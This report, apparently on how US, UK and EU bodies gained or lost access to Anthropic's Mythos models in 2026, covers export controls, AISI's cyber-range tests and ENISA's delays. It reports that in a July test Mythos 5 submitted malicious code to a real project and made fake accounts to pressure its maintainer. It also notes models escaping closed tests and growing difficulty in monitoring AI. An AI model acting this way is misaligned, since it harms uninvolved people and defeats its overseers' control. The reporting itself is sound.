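Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting Anthropic's foreign employees, the organisations on an attached list and those organisations' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

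The exemption made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A Canadian engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5 again, while an engineer at a Canadian power company could not, even if the two grids were connected. This makes some sense if the worry was a foreign spy with an account, since a listed employer can vouch for its staff. The exemption also meant that the US government was now approving the users of Mythos 5 by name, eleven weeks after Anthropic had itself chosen the first users of Mythos Preview.

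On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that exports of "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer needed a licence. S&P Global therefore misstates the legal position when it describes the order as "partially reversed".

It is closer to the truth about who could use Mythos 5. In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic promised Fable 5 to users globally from 1 July, but described Mythos 5 as back only for "a set of US organizations". It said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. In a one-line notice added on 1 July, Anthropic did say that access to both models "is now restored", which is probably the source of the confusion. The notice does not mention foreign partners, and it sits above text that says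 they were still waiting.

Fable 5 was available abroad on 1 July. Anthropic could legally supply Mythos 5 abroad from 30 June, but nothing from Anthropic or the Commerce Department shows that any foreign partner had it on 1 July. Britain's AI Security Institute was using Mythos 5 by 28 July. For up to four weeks in between, Anthropic was still working out with the US government which foreigners could have the model, even though supplying it no longer required a licence.

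### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic first trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did say this of the old safeguards, its verdict is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account that the government's own assessment of the risks justified the order.

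Anthropic also made promises about future models. When one materially advances the frontier in an area that bears on national security, Anthropic will give selected parts of the US government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. It will lend the testers technical staff and set aside significant computing power for government testing and research. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It will also work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

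It is hard to judge how much of this was a concession, because Anthropic had worked with American testers for nearly two years and presented the list as a mixture of existing practice and new proposals. Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June are better evidence that he had asked for something. In the first, he recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. In the second, according to DW, he tied the end of the controls to a promise to detect and deal with security risks proactively. He also wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a broader aim than fixing one flaw in a filter.

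The promises of early access listed on 30 June applied only to the United States government, although Britain's institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, as Anthropic pointed out on 12 June.

### From a voluntary scheme to an unpublished one

The promise of early access fitted an executive order that President Trump had issued on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber abilities to help decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and the developer and the government would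 choose those partners together. A draft that Trump had declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

A foreign bank may have to wait through both stages. If a developer has a covered model ready on 1 September and the government takes its full 30 days, trusted partners get access on 1 October. A bank that is not among them waits until the general release, for which the order sets no date, and may then get only the version with full safeguards. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models, but does not mention allies.

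The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. This clause limits only the powers that flow from that section, and Lutnick relied on export law, so the June directive did not strictly contradict it, although Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the directive a stark contradiction. The Center, a think tank hostile to the administration, has a stronger example in GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved the broad release on 8 July.

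Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon cannot fully explain the order against it, because OpenAI, which was on better terms with Washington, also had to hold back its model in the same month, although it received a request rather than an order with penalties attached. The quarrel may have made officials less patient, and Just Security reported in June a suspicion that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of it.

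By mid-July, CNBC's sources were saying that the administration now dictated, as a general practice, which companies could have the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. A White House official replied that the administration did not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both statements may be accurate, since a company that does what officials ask never needs a formal approval. Kessler told Congress that same week that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme, which is a reason they might do what officials ask.

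The framework remained secret. Fortune reported that officials went through a draft in Washington on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The administration finalised the text that month. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question already had practical importance, because in September an American request had affected British testers' access to Anthropic's next model.

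Commerce published one relevant rule before the end of the year, and it concerns hardware. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule restricts remote use by controlling the sale of the chips, which are physical goods that plainly fall under export law. It does not adopt the June letter's theory that using a model is itself an export.

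The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule, which had remained law but gone unenforced since May 2025. It also removed the entry for model weights, the only published export control written specifically for frontier models. Without that entry, foreign customers had no public text they could use to work out whether they would get access to the next model.

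## Why did the United Kingdom get access first, and how secure is that access?

Britain got Mythos early because it had built a testing body that AI developers found worth working with. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. But AISI had no right to the model. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The White House had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October.

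### What AISI offers developers

AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, and only new legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. AISI therefore has to offer something companies want, which takes money and skilled people.

The British government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), while CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure appears to be a total rather than an annual budget, but even spread over five years it would come to about $96 million a year, more than nine times CAISI's budget.

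The money pays for people who could work at the companies whose models they test. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior researchers have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Salaries below the top posts reach £145,000, and many employees turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to join the institute. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

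AISI also has ties to British intelligence that a university laboratory would struggle to match. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the spring, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI requires security vetting for some jobs, and the highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten years of UK residence. Clearance matters because some of the knowledge needed to judge a model is secret. If a model describes how to make a nerve agent, for example, a tester with clearance can check the answer against classified work, while an outsider may not be able to tell whether the recipe would work.

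The most direct benefit for a developer is that skilled attackers look for holes in its safeguards before criminals do. In the spring, AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team reports such problems to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. The New York Times found that AISI had discovered major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

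The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The hardest one so far took five months to build. AISI runs models from different companies through the same range, so it can make comparisons that no developer could credibly make alone. These comparisons were useful to Anthropic in April, when critics suspected the company of exaggerating the abilities of a model they couldn't try.

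The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, and good testers give developers a reason to grant that access. If access were interrupted for long, AISI would therefore probably lose some of its staff as well as miss tests.

AISI's access has limits even when relations are good. Its researchers do not learn how developers trained their models, so they mostly have to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour.

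### The April test of Mythos Preview

AISI published its test results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One of the two kinds of test it ran was capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

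Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI therefore also used a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

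Those attempts were more uneven than the average suggests. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. Mythos Preview did much better than its predecessor mainly because it sometimes completed every step. That is still a serious change, because an attacker can try again after a failure.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked much of the protective software that real companies use. The model started with a foothold inside the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial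 equipment. However, it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A tester who had seen only the first version of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the later one, though both had the same name. To keep its assessments accurate, AISI needs repeated access to each model, and the developer can refuse each new request.

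### What the government did with the results

AISI measures the threat, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on how to respond. In April they gave mostly basic advice: install updates, restrict who can use which systems, and keep logs. AISI also directed companies to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme meant to protect organisations from common online attacks. The two bodies published joint guidance on how defenders could use frontier models and prepare for them. By May the NCSC had also published advice on finding vulnerabilities with AI.

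The warnings grew sharper during the year. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said this could happen because attackers could now find and exploit old, tolerated flaws on a far larger scale. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

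Ministers' actions are harder to trace. The findings could reach them quickly because Leung also advised the prime minister on AI. The visible result was advice, but nobody outside government can tell how much AISI's tests, rather than other intelligence, shaped it.

The published advice gave Britain little advantage over its neighbours, since a Portuguese bank could read it on the same day as a British one. Any real advantage came from what AISI did not publish, because it shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. British security officials may therefore have learned much more about Mythos than their European counterparts did, but the size of that advantage is secret. AISI's testing access also did not let British banks run Mythos on their own code.

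### Mythos 5.1 goes out untested by Britain

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 to test before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper claimed this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

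That claim is too broad, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic. (ITPro also writes that AISI got Mythos 5 in April, but the April model was Mythos Preview.)

Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. In its launch announcement, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners in the United States and abroad. Foreign companies in Project Glasswing therefore had to wait too, which makes a general rule of giving Americans access first a more likely explanation than a quarrel with AISI.

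A quarrel was possible, because AISI had just had a serious accident with one of Anthropic's models. During a cyber test in July, Mythos 5 took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, according to a later investigation (AISI, 2026). The attempt did no real harm. AISI published a report on the incident and then tightened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems. There is no evidence that Anthropic hesitated to send AISI its next model, though a developer might reasonably have done so after AISI let the last one reach the internet. Anthropic was also in a poor position to complain, since its own models had broken out of supposedly closed tests run for the company.

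British officials privately feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies, according to the Financial Times. The government was much milder in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. The government had little to gain from attacking a company in the press while it depended on that company's goodwill.

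### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. This was a request, unlike the June directive, which carried the threat of penalties. But the companies had seen in June what the government could do to a developer that displeased it.

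A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this policy of going first applied to every new frontier model.

The first reason makes sense for defensive access, because Washington will want to finish its own repairs before many other people start looking for flaws in the same code. It is a much weaker reason to delay AISI, which measures models and reports flaws to their makers. The official did not argue, at least in the published remarks, that every additional copy of a model creates another chance for a leak, though AISI's accident in July gives some support to that argument.

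Earlier testing also casts doubt on the claim of a standing policy. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and neither country had to wait for the other to finish. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra would be consistent with the policy if American testers had already finished with that model, which is possible but not publicly known.

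Going second matters because the time before a launch is short. Suppose a developer finishes a model two weeks before it plans to release it. If American and British testers start on the same day, both can report flaws while the developer can still fix them before launch. If the Americans go first and need the full two weeks, AISI gets the model on launch day, when criminals can start looking for the same flaws. The developer also loses out, particularly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made this point when he called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent".

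It is unclear how many models the request affected. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. If Kelly is right, these models were already public when the request became known, and AISI had missed its chance to test them before release. Neither company would comment to reporters. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

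### The White House changes its mind

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, and that American developers could again give AISI their models before release without getting into trouble with the White House. Reuters relayed the Telegraph's report, and The Straits Times published the Reuters version as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

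Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories. The interruption was probably longer, because ONCD must have made its request before Politico heard about it, and AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report.

Nobody has given an official reason for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters, which described the change as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Trump's AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters took this as a sign that the administration was becoming less hostile to safety rules. That is at most a hint about the administration's general attitude. British lobbying is another possible reason. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister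 after the April tests, met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before the story broke, but there is no public evidence that they discussed it.

The terms, like the motive, are unclear. The Telegraph's story establishes that developers may share models with AISI before release, but not whether American agencies still get them first or whether the permission has an end date. Britain lost its access after a request and regained it when that request was reversed, both without explanation, so AISI has little basis for predicting what will happen with the next model.

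### Testing resumes

The Next Web suggested in September that the omission of Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. By that standard it now does, because AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI used the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, which warns that it is getting harder to catch AI systems doing things they should not.

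OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also without cyber safeguards. The institute tested it from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. The test used a new range called Zero Energy, which AISI had built with the security firm SpecterOps and whose design the NCSC reviewed. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

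GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

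Even allowing for the limits of both tests, the change since April is striking. In April the best model beat a small, poorly protected network in 3 of 10 attempts, and seven months later another model beat a much better protected one every time. However, Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Customers also get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI said it expected to test other companies' models in future, so no Mythos model has a published Zero Energy score.

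The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh argued that progress in frontier models changed the risks for every organisation. The British system is supposed to work this way, with a developer giving AISI access to a model for a few days, AISI finding out what it can do, and the NCSC warning the public. If OpenAI had withheld the model in November, as Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, the NCSC would have had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment or wait for the launch.

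### Who heard first about the weaknesses in cryptography?

In December it emerged that access to findings made with the models was also at stake. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, disclose their methods or date the discoveries more precisely than "in recent months".

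The public first heard on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and ONCD announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these methods.

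On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the agency had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but referred journalists to the NSA on who had made it and why the details were secret. Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment of the danger, according to The News International (2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

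So the companies told the US government, which then told the British government. How long the British government had to wait is not public, and it is unclear whether anyone told ENISA or another EU body before the announcement. The companies' statement mentions no EU institution, but this is weak evidence that the EU was left out, because the statement doesn't mention Britain either, and Britain had received a briefing. A better reason to suspect it is that Britain belongs to the Five Eyes alliance and no EU member state does, although the US also shares secrets with individual European governments in other ways.

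By Whitehouse's account, the news came from the American government, through an intelligence partnership decades older than AISI. AISI's relationship with the developers does not appear to have helped. If Britain had depended on AISI alone, it might have been able to test the latest models without knowing what the companies had found with unreleased ones. Britain also has a reason to avoid a public fight with Washington over model access, because it relies on Washington for such warnings.

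### How long can Britain rely on this?

Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, thinks the arrangement has little future. After the Mythos 5.1 report he wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so could see a network of foreign institutes that need early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

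Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, agreed that AISI was weak but wanted to strengthen it by making independent testing compulsory. He wrote that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Compulsory testing would help with models that companies want to sell in Britain, because the government could make testing a condition of sale. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. A company would also be in a difficult position if British law required it to submit a model for testing and the White House asked it not to.

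Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful. They accept that AISI can no longer count on privileged access and faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. But they point out that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and that evaluators in other countries, including the United States, use its open-source testing software, Inspect. They think this expertise would remain valuable even if AISI did less pre-release testing, and they suggest other work it could take on.

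The autumn's events support parts of both positions. Both companies gave AISI their next flagship models within weeks of the reversal, which would be unlikely if Washington had decided to shut the institute out. But Britain regained access because an American office reversed its decision, and McBride's argument is about that dependence on American decisions. His two-year deadline is a guess that the November tests can't refute.

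Britain's continued access depends in large part on whether the United States still needs its help with testing. As long as CAISI has a small fraction of AISI's money, early British tests give American officials and companies information they would otherwise have to pay for or do without. If Congress funded CAISI on the British scale, that reason to share would mostly disappear.

AISI's expertise would also gradually lose value without early access. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, testers who had seen no new model for a year would know only models that could handle tasks about a sixth as long as current models can. AISI could still do good research on publicly available models, including downloadable ones, which were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. But the government created AISI to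 find out what the most dangerous models can do before everyone else does, and without early access it would find out at about the same time.

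## Why did the European Union wait until September 2026?

Anthropic is not known to have offered Mythos to the European Union before the end of May, and the two sides then took more than three months to put the offer into effect. An American export order blocked access for only part of that time. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 93 days after it launched Mythos 5, and nine days after Mythos 5.1 superseded Mythos 5. ENISA may have started testing a few days before the confirmation. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has publicly explained the delay.

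### April: Germany talks, nobody tests

On 11 April, four days after the launch, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), said her agency was in contact with Anthropic. She said the developers had given the agency some insight into how Mythos Preview worked, but her staff had not yet been able to test it (*Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026).

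Politico then spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe. Only the BSI confirmed that it was in talks about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office spoke to the company regularly under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but did not say whether it had access to Mythos. Some authorities had received partial information, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

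Partial information about a model is a poor substitute for access to it. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency told Politico that the impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. An agency in that position can pass Anthropic's warning on to hospitals and power companies, but it can't tell them how reliable the warning is. AISI, by contrast, published its own measurements that same week.

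Plattner told Politico that whether tools this powerful would ever reach the open market was an urgent question, and that the answer would affect national and European security and sovereignty. Nothing made public since then shows that the BSI has had access to Mythos.

### Banks and finance ministers

Banks were worried almost as early. By 16 April German banks were examining the risks with the authorities, and the financial regulator BaFin told firms to be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). European Central Bank supervisors also planned to question bankers about the model. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, thought banks had particular reason to worry because they run old software and are so closely connected that one failure can cause others.

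The other complaint was about competition, because several large American banks already had the model. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, said that "all relevant institutions" should have access to avoid "competitive distortions", as Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported.

The Eurogroup, the regular meeting of euro-area finance ministers, discussed the subject on 4 May. Agence Europe's *Euro area ministers review development of digital finance* describes a wider discussion that also covered crypto-assets and the digital euro. Before the meeting Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, said the EU had to work out how to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). The ministers were therefore asking for more than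 the Commission later obtained, which was access for one EU agency.

### The empty chair and OpenAI's offer

The European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May and invited Anthropic, which declined, citing short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, said talks with Anthropic had not led to access. The officials who came were calmer than many of the lawmakers. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models that anyone could buy. He expected a few painful years but not "security's doomsday".

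On 11 May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic and that its talks with OpenAI were at a different stage. OpenAI was offering the AI Office, European governments and businesses GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model for security work, and briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that "AI labs like ours shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", as Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026).

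The offer was good publicity for OpenAI when its rival had offered nothing, but it was also useful. Even the ordinary GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, so a European agency with OpenAI's cyber model could have learned a lot about the kind of threat that Mythos posed. It is unclear when ENISA first used an OpenAI cyber model. The earliest one that the Commission later said ENISA had received was a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

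Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were angry about the exclusion. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, of the liberal Renew group, demanded access "on equal terms". She said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see", but she did not say Washington was responsible for the exclusion. Sandro Gozi, from the same group, called it a lesson that Europe could not depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. An invitation from Anthropic would have met Yon-Courtin's demand but would not have addressed Gozi's concern, because Anthropic could later withdraw access. That month 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calling for ENISA to get the model.

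### The offer of 1 June

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access, a visit announced in Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing as its first EU body, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

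When news of Anthropic's offer broke on Monday 1 June, some headlines treated the matter as settled, but ENISA's spokesperson said, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." Dubois and Murgia reported in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (2026) that one open condition was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model. For example, if ENISA wanted Mythos to examine the software behind an EU border database, the model would have to read that software, and a list of its weak points would pass through computers outside the EU's control.

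The other known issue was security on the European side. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks who said that the EU had to set up a framework guaranteeing "secure access". Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* also reports that the EU needed a mechanism with suitable safeguards before ENISA could start.

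The offer must have concerned Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 did not come out until 9 June. The product changed during the negotiations, and several later accounts confuse the two models. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, for example, says that Anthropic promised ENISA Mythos 5 at the start of June and had released it in April. Mythos 5 also came with Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic, which can't have made European worries about data easier to settle.

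The US directive then kept ENISA from accessing Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said countries must be able to help shape the technology, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister* (2026).

Anthropic appeared before the Parliament's committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg spoke of "additional geopolitical complexity" and said Anthropic was working with the US government on a framework that would give customers and governments around the world some predictability. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". Dirk Gotink, another Dutch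 MEP, was more troubled by Washington, and said the transatlantic partnership was perhaps less solid than Europeans had expected.

One report, Outsourcing Today's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, said in July that ENISA had already gained restricted access to the model through Glasswing. Outsourcing Today probably mistook the invitation for actual use. An ENISA official had said in early June that the agency had no active access, and in September the Commission presented the start of testing as new. ENISA could still have used Mythos Preview between those dates, since the June directive did not cover that version, but no EU statement suggests that it did.

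### What ENISA received in September

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA may share its findings with national agencies, or search the software of a bank or hospital that asks for help. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of the model ENISA has. Any safeguards left on could hide part of the model's ability from ENISA's tests.

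ENISA had also received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a week after that model's release on 3 September. The five-month wait for Mythos makes Anthropic look much worse than OpenAI, but the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had already launched Astra, whereas Mythos 5 never went on general sale. OpenAI was much quicker than Anthropic to include the EU, but AISI had tested Astra before its launch, and there is no evidence that OpenAI gave ENISA the same head start.

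The Commission said on 10 September that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes that version as reserved for verified organisations. AISI didn't have it then either, so on this model the EU was no worse off than Britain. Britain moved ahead again in the autumn, when AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. No public report shows ENISA receiving 5.1 or 5.2 by early December. It may have received them without an announcement, since Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a new access programme on 6 October.

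ENISA appears to have published nothing about what Mythos 5 did in its tests, though it may have shared findings with governments privately. In a July paper written before it had the model, ENISA (2026) argued that frontier AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Its annual threat report, published on 22 September, analyses incidents from 2025, according to ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*. A Portuguese power company that wants published measurements of a Mythos model still has to get them from the British institute or from Anthropic.

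### Companies that may have been ahead of ENISA

Some EU organisations joined Glasswing before September. When Anthropic expanded it on 2 June, the new members included organisations in seven EU member states (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden), according to a Financial Times report relayed in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Poland and Portugal are not among the countries named, though the report names only 14 of "more than 15".

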